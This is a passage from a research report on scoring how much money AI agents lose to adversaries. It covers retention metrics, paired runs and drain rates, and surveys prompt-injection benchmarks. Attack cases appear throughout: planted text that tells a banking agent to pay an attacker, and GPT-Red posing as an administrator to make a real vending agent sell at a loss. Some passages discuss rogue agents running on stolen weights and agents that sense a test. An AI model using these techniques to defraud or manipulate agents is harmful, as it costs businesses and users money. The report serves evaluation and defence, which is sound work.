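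A company that wants to deploy an agent should test it with the controls it will have in use. An evaluator concerned with rogue agents needs to remove controls that depend on an owner, including refunds, spending limits that only the owner can change, and the person who confirms unusual payments. The evaluator should still allow controls that the agent could use without an owner, such as a smart contract or a program it writes to check payments.

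The evaluator could give the agent an unprotected wallet and ordinary programming tools, and leave it alone for a while before any adversary appears. Many current agents could probably write a program that enforces a daily spending limit. It is less certain that they would do so unprompted, or keep the limit when a supplier offers a large discount for paying a year in advance.

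## How should keeping money be scored?

An agent's final balance, which Vending-Bench 2 averages over five runs, can't separate how well the agent earns money from how well it protects that money from adversaries.

Suppose Agent A and Agent B each start with $500 and finish with $1,500. Agent A earned $4,000 and lost $3,000 to adversaries, while Agent B earned $1,000 and lost nothing. Their final balances are the same. However, Agent A would finish with $4,500 if its developer could stop the thefts, while better defences would not change Agent B's balance.

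The scoring method below was developed for this report. None of the benchmarks discussed so far uses all of it, but most of its parts have precedents in research on prompt injection, markets and the economics of security.

### A retention score

The basic score is the share of its money that an agent keeps from adversaries:

retention = 1 − adversarial loss ÷ (starting balance + earnings after ordinary costs)

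The part in brackets is what the agent would have had with the same earnings and no thefts. Retention is 1 − 3,000/4,500, or 33%, for Agent A and 1 − 0/1,500, or 100%, for Agent B. Ordinary costs come off first because wasting money on unpopular stock leaves an agent with less to keep but isn't theft. If ordinary costs have used up everything, the agent had nothing to retain, and the evaluator should report no score instead of a perfect one.

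The evaluator also has to decide how much of a bad purchase counts as a loss. Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, has a useful formula for this. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer needs and 0 otherwise. By the same logic, an agent that pays a lying supplier $100 for stock worth $60 has lost $40. If the stock never arrives, it has lost the full $100.

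Some attacks cost the victim money without enriching the attacker. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up an agent's bill for using its model. The money goes to the model's provider, and the agent can carry on with its proper task, so the extra spending looks like an ordinary running cost in its accounts. AgentDoS, an earlier project the paper cites, found that 16 of 20 open-source agents had flaws, 36 in total, that let an attacker exhaust resources. *Adversarial trading* (2021) simulated a market with simple computer traders, not language models, and added one that tried to fool the market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell. The market maker did worse, but the adversary also lost about 50,000 on average, and the other traders benefited. A retention score should therefore count the agent's loss from an attack, regardless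 of who ends up with the money.

Refunds and prices can change the score greatly. For example, most of the money stolen from Grok's wallet reportedly came back. The score before refunds is a better measure of how well an agent protects itself, but whether it can pay its bills depends more on what it has after refunds. The evaluator should value tokens that are hard to sell, such as Lobstar Wilde's, at the price the agent could actually have got.

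### The cost of suspicion

An agent that deals with nobody has a retention of 100%. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test in which models traded cryptocurrency using historical prices. The test was run with clean prices, with random noise, and with false signals designed to mislead common trading strategies. Seven of the twelve models in the main comparison scored between about 32 and 34 out of 100 in every condition. Yuan and colleagues think these models traded very little or bought once and held, and they call the result "robustness through inaction".

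Gemma3-27B had the highest average score, but its scores also varied the most, from 62.7 with clean prices to 34.2 with noise. Yuan and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as the most exploitable model, because random noise hurt it more than deception did. It scored 55.2 when the false signals were aimed at traders. Each model had only one run, so luck could explain part of the difference. The broader point about inaction doesn't depend on this model, and it means an evaluator should always report retention together with earnings.

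But low earnings have many causes. To find out whether suspicion is one of them, the evaluator can take the honest deals that an agent should have accepted and calculate the share it refused. This is easy in a simulation, where the designer knows which suppliers are honest.

Research on prompt injection has a similar measure. *CT0* (2026) tested software guards on agents doing 32 banking, travel and office tasks, with two attacks per task. Without a guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 23 of 32 tasks when nobody attacked. One guard cut successful attacks to four, but the agents then completed only 13 tasks.

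Whether such a guard is worth having depends on how much each fraud costs. Suppose an agent receives 95 honest offers worth $10 each and five fraudulent ones that would each cost it $100. If it accepts them all, it makes $950 and loses $500, for a gain of $450. A guard that performed as in *CT0* would stop three quarters of the frauds but also 10 in every 23 honest deals. The agent would then make about $537 and lose $125, for a gain of about $412. Ignoring the starting balance, its retention would rise from 47% to 77%, but it would have $38 less than without the guard. If each fraud cost $200, the guard would turn a loss of $50 into a gain of about $287.

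*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms. As an agent spends more on defence, its expected loss from attacks falls, and the best level of spending balances the two. The spending includes extra model use and delays while the agent runs checks. An evaluator should add the profit from honest deals the agent turned down, which could easily be the largest item.

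Some defences reduce an agent's task success much less than others. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), detectors that discard a whole message when part of it looks malicious also discard information the agent needs. An agent with such a detector could miss a genuine bill because somebody had added a malicious line to it. *PIPETTE* proposes a defence that tells the model to ignore the malicious part and use the rest. With one model, this reduced success on ordinary tasks only from 93.8% to 92.8%. The loss was larger under one attack adapted to the defence, where the defended model completed 87.5% of its tasks, compared with 97.5% for the undefended model. An evaluator should therefore measure how much a defence reduces task success both with and without attacks.

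The right amount of suspicion depends on how common dishonesty is. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models people who delegate work to AI agents that may exaggerate their abilities. Users who adjusted for the exaggeration could avoid some of the harm, but most of it came from the loss of reliable information, which scepticism could not restore. When more than 73% of the agents were good enough for the job, trusting users did better than sceptical users who had underestimated the agents. If half the suppliers in a test are cheats, a very suspicious agent will do well, but the same agent might go out of business in a market where only one in 100 cheats. The evaluator should therefore publish the proportion of dishonest parties, and preferably test more than one proportion.

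Excessive suspicion also hurts honest sellers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated markets that penalise sellers with poor reputations, and measured how much of their business honest sellers kept. Under two standard reputation formulas, honest sellers lost 4% of their sales. An agent that sells its own work could lose income this way even if nobody steals from it.

### Paired runs

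Suspicion and theft both leave an agent with less money than it would have had in an honest world. Paired runs, with and without adversaries, measure the total:

cost of adversaries = final balance without them − final balance with them

If both runs start with the same balance, this equals the adversarial loss plus the fall in earnings. Suppose Agents A and B would each have earned $4,000 if everyone had been honest.

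| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | $500 | $500 |
| Earnings with adversaries | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Adversarial loss | $3,000 | $0 |
| Final balance with adversaries | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Retention | 33% | 100% |
| Final balance without adversaries | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Cost of adversaries | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The adversaries cost each agent $3,000. Agent A lost it to theft, and Agent B never earned it. If Agent B also refused most of the honest deals it was offered, suspicion is the likely reason. Earnings can also fall because an agent spends time arguing with cheats or has no money left to buy stock after a theft.

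The closest precedent is *AgentDojo* (2024), a prompt injection benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and one attack plants text telling the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark reports how often the agent completes tasks without an attack, how often it completes them properly during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Attacks lowered the task completion rates of most of the 2024 models by 10 to 25 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't measure how much money the agent loses.

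Researchers sometimes use the same name for different measures. *AgentDojo* defines "utility under attack" as the share of cases in which the agent completes its task without harmful side effects. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses the same term but gives an agent full marks if it obeys the attacker and still finishes the user's task, which makes sense in a study of attacks that users don't notice. An agent that paid both the user's bill and the attacker would fail the first measure and pass the second, so anyone comparing published results has to check the definitions.

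In the comparison run, it is better to replace the dishonest suppliers with honest ones than to remove them, because having fewer suppliers may itself reduce the agent's earnings. *Adversarial trading* ran its market with no extra trader, with one that behaved randomly, and with an adversary. The market maker did worse when either trader was added. Comparing the adversary's market only with the one that had no extra trader would therefore have blamed malice for some losses caused by ordinary disturbance.

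In Microsoft's market, sellers in the comparison condition described themselves honestly. Agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, so a dishonest seller could win business just by replying quickly. Comparing its results with those of an honest seller in the same position shows how much the dishonesty added.

Small changes in wording can also affect the result. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) gave some of *AgentDojo*'s harmless tools threatening names. Success on ordinary tasks that needed those tools fell by about 5.4 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.7 to 10), though the agents still used the tools in 99.6% of runs. The two runs in a pair should therefore use the same tools and instructions and differ only in how the other parties behave.

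Evaluators also need to check that each attack reached the agent. If the agent never opens the folder containing a malicious invoice, a careless scorer will record that the agent resisted the attack. The test system in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) stops a run if the place meant to hold the planted text doesn't exist. It also checks the details of each action, so that a legitimate database query doesn't count as a successful attack. For retention, the evaluator should record how many dishonest offers the agent read.

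A simulation also lets evaluators label individual transactions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) divided sellers' profits into honest and dishonest parts. Dishonest profit was about 23% of the total in a market that relied on reputation, and 5% when sellers also had to back their claims with a warrant. An evaluator could label an agent's losses in the same way and compare their total with the difference between the paired runs. If the agent finishes $3,700 poorer in the adversarial run but the labeled losses add up to only $3,000, the other $700 is lost income, unlabeled fraud, or luck.

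Luck can have a large effect on the gap between paired balances because the two runs diverge as soon as the agent makes a different choice. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of $2,000 across pairs. With five pairs, the average gap has a 95% margin of error of about $2,500, so a true cost of $1,500 could easily go unnoticed. With 60 pairs, the margin is about $500.

### Counting drains

Average retention can be the same whether every agent loses a little or one agent loses everything. If ten agents with equal funds each lose 10% of their money, their average retention is 90%. It is also 90% if nine lose nothing and one loses everything. Retention also depends on when a theft happens. An agent that loses its first $500 on the first day and then earns $4,000 has a retention of 89%, although the thief took everything it had at the time. The evaluator should therefore also report the share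 of runs that end in a drain.

Scoring drains requires a precise threshold, chosen in advance. One reasonable definition of a drain would be the loss of at least 90% of the balance to one adversary within a day. The evaluator should also fix the valuation method, since whether Lobstar Wilde's transfer counts as a drain depends on it. *TraderBench* includes a related measure, the largest fall from a peak, but it makes up only 15% of the cryptocurrency score, so an agent could go bankrupt once and still do reasonably well overall. The main score in Dai and colleagues' test of cryptocurrency questions uses the majority answer from five runs. If an evaluator scored drains that way, a model that lost everything in two runs out of five would appear safe.

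Five runs are too few to show that drains are rare. If the true chance of a drain is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, p is 45%, which means a model drained in nearly half its runs still has a one-in-20 chance of getting through five without a drain. For 60 runs, p falls to 4.9%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 runs. Small samples also make it hard to compare models. If two equally vulnerable models have three drains between them in five runs each, all three will be on the same model about one time in six.

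The formula also applies to published scores of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario was one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, an agent facing 100 such attacks would have a 90% chance of falling for at least one. The real rate may be far lower, and 129 clean results are much better evidence than five. But the calculation holds only if later attacks resemble those in the test, and thieves have good reason to try new ones.

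The time until the first drain also matters, because an agent robbed in its first week is in a different position from one robbed after 11 months. Runs that finish without a drain complicate the average, because the evaluator knows only that the first drain would have come later. One solution is to divide the total days that all the agents survived before a drain by the number of drains. Suppose that in 60 year-long runs, three agents are drained, on days 40, 100 and 200, and the other 57 last the full 365 days. The 60 agents survived 21,145 days in total, or about 7,000 days per drain. This method assumes that every day is equally dangerous. If adversaries prefer rich targets, the danger will grow with the balance, and the evaluator should report the early and late months separately.

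A simulated year uses many millions of tokens, so 60 full runs may be expensive. An evaluator could instead save an agent's memory and accounts partway through the year and start many short runs from that point, each with a different adversary. But these runs share a history, so if the agent happened to write itself a good rule about suppliers in the first month, every run would benefit from it.

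### Money extracted for a given effort

An agent may keep all its money in a test simply because the adversaries did little. Exploitability therefore needs a measure that includes the effort they made:

exploitability = money extracted ÷ cost of the attack

Here the relevant amount is what the adversary gets, because that determines whether robbing the agent is worthwhile. The adversary's cost should include time, model fees and any money spent to win the agent's trust.

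Research on prompt injection usually measures effort in attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of about 3.2%, or one in 31 attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a similar overall rate, with over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts.

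These figures probably understate the effort needed for a real theft. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the agent's earlier conversation and told them exactly which action to make it take, whereas a thief would have to find out much of this. The competition's prize money came to less than $5 per success, but this excludes the participants' time.

Anthropic reports how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on one attempt 0.2% of the time and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

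An evaluator can't reliably calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. If each attempt on Opus 5 were independent, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts would be about 3%, rather than the actual 2%. The gap is much larger for the older Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that one attack on a version that controlled a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Apparently some situations are easy to exploit and others remain hard however often an attacker tries. An evaluator should therefore measure success after one, ten and 100 attempts, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* does, instead of extrapolating from the first.

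To compare the cost of an attack with the money it brings in, the evaluator has to convert attempts into dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, and gives a statistical lower limit on that cost for models where none was found. An evaluator could estimate the cost of theft in the same way.

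The cost per victim depends heavily on how many agents share a weakness. Suppose it costs $2,000 to develop a message that works on half of all copies of an agent, and ten cents to send it to each copy. Each copy holds $600. Against one agent, the adversary can expect to take $300, or 15 cents for every dollar spent. Against 100 copies, the adversary can expect to take $30,000 after spending $2,010, or about $15 for every dollar. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so evaluators can realistically expect some reuse. The evaluator should report the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of repeating it.

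An adversary's gain is also easy to overstate. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) planted false news items for AI trading agents to read. An item cost less than a cent to generate and caused each agent to place orders worth about $16,000. But an agent that buys $16,000 of shares still owns them. The paper estimates, from a formula rather than from the experiment, that an attacker who traded ahead of the orders would make about $10 per agent. That would be an excellent return, especially if many agents read the same news, but it is only about 1/1,600 of the value of the orders.

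### Choosing the adversaries

The scores depend on who attacks the agent and how. Fixed attacks, which are the same for every model, make models easy to compare, but developers can prepare for them. *AgentDojo* (2024) warned that it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack. By June 2026, attacks on *AgentDojo* rarely worked on GPT-5.3 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), so the benchmark could no longer distinguish much between the best models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

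Adaptive adversaries more realistically represent what an agent would face once thieves had studied it, but they make results harder to compare because each model faces different attacks. A sensible compromise is to run a fixed set of attacks on every model, then give adaptive adversaries the same amount of time and money to attack each model.

People make inventive adversaries, but they are expensive and they get bored, as Anthropic's employees did with the office shop. Results also depend on who takes part, since a few skilled participants accounted for a large part of the successes in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. AI adversaries can repeat the same pressure thousands of times. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, found that a small model running on a local machine could expose weaknesses in agents built on much larger models if it had a library of tricks and a plan for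 using them over several exchanges. He works for the company behind the software, and says subtle cases still need checking with a stronger model. An evaluator could use AI adversaries for most runs and people for a sample. If people extract far more money, the AI adversaries are too weak for a good score against them to be reassuring.

The adversaries also need enough time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, each attacker could plant only one piece of text, which the agent read once. That tests prompt injection reasonably well, but it is too short to test fraud well. A dishonest supplier might deliver on time for months before asking for a large payment in advance, and only a long run would show whether the agent refuses.

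The amount of money at stake matters for a similar reason. If a simulated thief tries equally hard for $500 and $50,000, the test can't show whether wealth makes an agent a more attractive target. The evaluator could repeat the test with balances of, say, $500, $5,000 and $50,000, and give adversaries a larger budget when they can see a larger balance. Human testers could keep a share of whatever they extract, so that they, like real thieves, stop when further effort isn't worthwhile.

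An agent's controls should be the same in both runs of a pair, because they can change the results a lot. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 that succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The same attack never succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even without the safeguards. An evaluator should therefore name the controls and report results separately for email, web browsing and any other route to the money.

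### Agents that suspect a simulation

Chopra tried to convince one of his money-making agents that its world was real by saying so in its instructions. This backfired, and the agent began its reasoning by asking what was real. Chopra had suspected that the threat of death led agents to recognise the simulation. He tentatively concluded that it is extremely hard to build a simulation that agents mistake for reality. He also suggested that safety training might play a part, if an agent that feels pushed towards an unsafe task resolves the conflict by deciding that nothing is at stake, but both ideas are guesses.

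Suspecting a test could raise or lower an agent's retention. An agent that thinks the money is imaginary may be careless with it, which would exaggerate its losses, while one that suspects a security test may be unusually careful, which would make it look safer than it is. Paired runs remove the problem only if the agent is equally suspicious in both, and it may not be, because an obvious scam is itself a sign of a test.

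Better simulators would help. Chopra's first simulator was inconsistent, and he discarded a run with a later one because it put details of the bitcoin wallet into every response. A test of retention would have to rule out such errors, since an agent might reasonably take the repeated wallet details as a sign of a fake world or a leak. The evaluator can also search the agent's recorded reasoning for signs of suspicion and compare retention in runs with and without them. This comparison is imperfect, because an agent may not write down its suspicions, and a scenario that arouses suspicion may also be easier or harder in other ways.

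Testing the agent in a small real business avoids most of this uncertainty, but it is slow and allows few runs. An evaluator could run one such test with a few hundred dollars and invited adversaries, then simulate the same business many times. If the agent falls for similar tricks in both settings, the simulated drain rate is more credible. If it loses money only in the real business, the simulation probably makes the agent too cautious or uses adversaries that are too weak.

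## Is exploitability a temporary limit or a lasting handicap?

Many of the models in these experiments are at least a generation old, and their developers have since trained newer ones to resist manipulation. If that training succeeds, forecasters could largely ignore theft from agents within a few years, but agents will keep losing money however capable they become if adversaries improve just as quickly.

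Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. Absolute exploitability is how much a fixed adversary, with the same tricks and budget, can extract from an agent, while relative exploitability is how much the best current adversary can extract. Absolute exploitability can fall every year while relative exploitability stays level. Relative exploitability is the one that matters for an agent that depends on its own income, because thieves will use whatever tools are current.

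### The record on prompt injection

The best evidence that exploitability is a temporary limit comes from prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to Schneier on Security. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in their competition. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part.

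OpenAI reports similar progress. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. The attacker trains alongside several defenders. It earns a reward when a valid attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists and still finishes its original task, so each side faces stronger opponents as the other improves. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked successive models in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, its success rate fell with each model after GPT-5.3 and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks saved from the competition still worked on GPT-5.6, and the one apparent success was a grading error.

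GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, so it could be expected to do well against it. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by keeping some material out of the training, including the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks and all programming tasks. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks, and 89% in the best case. Some of the failures reflect grading errors, but a fair number of strong attacks evidently still worked.

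Anthropic's figures support the sceptic more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark was hardly an improvement on GPT-5.5's 20.8%. However, Anthropic sells a competing model. The two companies also used different attacks and conditions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, one would expect these results if training against one attacker mainly protects a model from that attacker.

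According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely fails when someone types an attack directly into the chat, but fails more often when the attack arrives through tools and outside content. Most attacks on an agent running a business would arrive the second way, in emails, invoices and product pages.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. A jailbreak persuades a model to give help that its developer has forbidden, so the claim is only indirect evidence about theft. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

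All these figures concern planted instructions or jailbreaks, so they don't measure whether newer models are better at spotting a supplier who lies about a delivery or a stranger who invents a sick uncle. The evidence that exploitability is temporary is therefore fairly strong for known prompt injections but thin for ordinary fraud.

### Adversaries improve with the same models

A thief can use a better model too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much this matters for jailbreaks. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to get forbidden help from the other. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse to take part. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many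 subjects.

More capable models were better at attacking and, with a few exceptions, harder to attack. For a given target, the researchers could predict success from the gap between the two models:

logit(success rate) = a + b × gap

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The gap is the difference between the attacker's and the target's capability scores after both are converted to logits, and a and b are numbers fitted to each target.

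For example, suppose a is 0 and b is 2. If attacker and target both score 60%, the gap is zero and the attack succeeds half the time. If only the target improves, to 80%, the gap becomes −0.98 and the success rate falls to about 12%. If both improve to 80%, the gap returns to zero and the success rate to 50%. In that case, the target's absolute exploitability has fallen a great deal, but its relative exploitability hasn't changed.

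Panfilov and colleagues conclude that people, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will become less effective at attacking future models, while increasingly capable open models will endanger systems already in use. They also found that an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and mathematics. This suggests that the attacks worked largely through persuasion, which fraudsters also need. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and giving forbidden advice is a different failure from handing over money, so the formula is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular rate of theft.

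OpenAI's experiment shows the same pattern within a single project. In a smaller test, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and a defender at several points in their training and matched them against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. The finished GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5 models.

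How exploitable a model looks can also depend on who attacks it. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The tasks also differed, so attack quality may not explain the whole difference, but the results of either test alone would mislead readers about the model's safety.

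However, a developer can use the best attacking model on its own models before anyone else has it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, which few thieves could afford. If developers' private attacking models stay ahead of the ones criminals use, each new model will already have encountered most of the attacks it will face, and relative exploitability could fall too.

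This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps updating the model. Once an agent is running on a fixed set of weights, adversaries can keep looking for new attacks. By the same formula, if the attacker improves from 60% to 80% while the target stays at 60%, the attack success rate rises from 50% to about 88%. A company would probably switch its agent to a newer model, but a rogue agent running on stolen weights would be cut off from its developer's updates and might become easier to rob each year. It could replace its model with a newer open one, or rent access to a commercial one under a false name, but it would then have to trust its successor to look after the money and pursue the same aims.

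### Capability and robustness can move apart

Current evidence doesn't justify skipping these measurements on the assumption that an agent capable enough to earn a living can also keep its money. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against the 13 models in their competition with the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, but a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time if there were no real link. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.73 and 0.29, so the result doesn't rule out a strong protective effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training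 matter more than its capability.

Recent Claude models provide a clearer example. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes another test of resistance to attacks, run without the company's additional safeguards. The table shows those results for models that reason before acting, alongside the Gray Swan results.

| Model | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | Anthropic's test without safeguards |
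|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four in the first test and best in the second. According to Anthropic's system card, it is less capable than the company's more advanced Opus and Mythos models. Mythos 5 was among the more robust models in the first test, but in the second, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Robustness therefore doesn't necessarily rise with intelligence, or even carry over from one kind of attack to another.

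Retention can also get worse from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed its predecessor on almost everything else, but it was more vulnerable to prompt injection and paid far more to fraudulent suppliers. Panfilov and colleagues found something similar among Meta's Llama models. Four of the earliest were much harder to jailbreak than expected for their capability, but later releases lost that advantage.

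These setbacks may support the view that exploitability is temporary, because if training determines robustness, developers can restore it, as Anthropic apparently did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But a developer can also drop that training because it is expensive or has unwelcome side effects, and a thief who steals a model's weights takes whichever version is available. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will keep its money.

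### Would a sophisticated agent remove its own weaknesses?

So far the improvement has come from developers, but a sufficiently capable agent would have its own reasons to become harder to rob, because keeping its money would make almost any goal easier to achieve. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a similar, older argument from philosophy in detail.

In that argument, an agent is exploitable if someone can offer it a series of trades that it wants to make at each step but that together guarantee it a loss. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a painting to a vase, the vase to a clock, and the clock to the painting, and will pay $1 for each swap it likes. It starts with the painting and pays a dealer to swap it for the clock, then the clock for the vase, then the vase for the painting. The agent has the painting again but is $3 poorer,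 and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

The next step in the argument is that people will work hard to make advanced AI competent. Being open to a money pump makes an agent less competent, so that work should remove the weakness. Since consistent preferences protect an agent from money pumps, advanced AI should end up with preferences consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the possible outcomes.

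Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it would remove exploitability altogether. Immunity is useful only if somebody is likely to exploit the weakness, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. Checking every choice for consistency also takes a great deal of computation, and developers could put the same effort into something more useful. Greater intelligence might even make an agent more exploitable, because an agent that sees finer distinctions has more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

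Most importantly for an agent with a wallet, Bales defines exploitability much more narrowly than being robbed or deceived. He points out that fraudsters work by giving people false information, not by leading them through a cycle of inconsistent preferences. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still pay a forged invoice, because it wants to pay what it owes and falsely believes it owes the money. So even if someone proved that advanced agents avoid money pumps, we would still know little about how much they would lose to adversaries.

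Bales ends with a weaker claim, that advanced AI will be pushed towards immunity to exploitation, especially in situations that it meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This claim applies to fraud better than the original one. An agent that receives fake invoices every week has a strong reason to start checking invoices, but much less reason to prepare for a trick nobody has tried yet, and new tricks are the most likely to succeed. Such an agent will probably lose little to common scams but remain open to an occasional large loss.

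A competent agent can also use the payment controls described earlier to limit how much money it can lose through a mistake, even if its judgement doesn't improve. This is probably the best argument that exploitability is a temporary limit, because a payment cap restricts losses even from an unknown attack. But it leaves open who can lift the cap.

### Copies share weaknesses

Copies of an AI agent start from the same weights and often the same instructions, so a fraudulent message that works on one copy has a good chance of working on another. People vary more. A story that fools one retired teacher may not fool another, so a fraudster has to approach many people.

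Suppose 100 agents each hold $600 and a certain message fools 2% of agents. If the agents are all different, the message will take about $1,200 from two of them, and the other 98 will carry on. If they are copies that always react alike, the message has a 98% chance of taking nothing and a 2% chance of taking all $60,000. The average loss is the same, but only the copies can all go bankrupt on the same day. Making copies of an agent is supposed to make it hard to eliminate, and a shared weakness reduces that protection.

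Real copies fall between these extremes. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models and replayed them on the same model in the same situation. The attacks worked again at least half the time. Copies that have been running for months would have different memories and suppliers, so their reactions would probably differ more.

An agent could diversify by running its copies on different models, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine defenders at once and found that its attacks often worked on only one of them. A mixture of models would therefore prevent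 some losses, but an attack good enough to beat the strongest model might well beat the rest.

Shared software can help the defence too. A copy that recognises a scam can warn all the others within seconds, far faster than news of a fraud spreads among people. This works only if at least one copy notices the theft and understands how it happened, and the others can tell a real warning from a forged one. Otherwise an adversary could send false warnings, for example claiming that the copies' usual supplier is a fraud and recommending a replacement.

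### Rehearsal

A fraudster targeting a person gets few chances, because a failed attempt makes the victim suspicious. But an adversary with access to the same model as an agent can try thousands of versions of an attack in private and send only the one that works. In a note, Bales raises the related possibility that an adversary might get hold of an advanced AI's source code and find forms of exploitation that wouldn't work on people.

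Wallace and colleagues tried something like this on a real business, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. They gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator. The business would lose more than $99.50 on every sale of the new item.

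The experiment was one trial against one small shop, and the attacker was probably the strongest of its kind at the time. The shop could have stopped this attack without a better model by checking the administrator's identity outside the conversation. But the experiment shows that practice on an imitation can carry over to a real business whose inner workings the attacker doesn't fully know.

How well an attacker can rehearse depends on the agent's model. Anyone can download an open model and practise on it without limit. The provider of a commercial model may notice thousands of suspicious requests and close the account. If a rogue agent runs on stolen weights, few people would have a copy to practise on, but the original developer would, and so might whoever stole the weights or bought them from the thief. The agent's instructions and memory would still be private, which makes rehearsal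 less exact.

### Trained to be helpful

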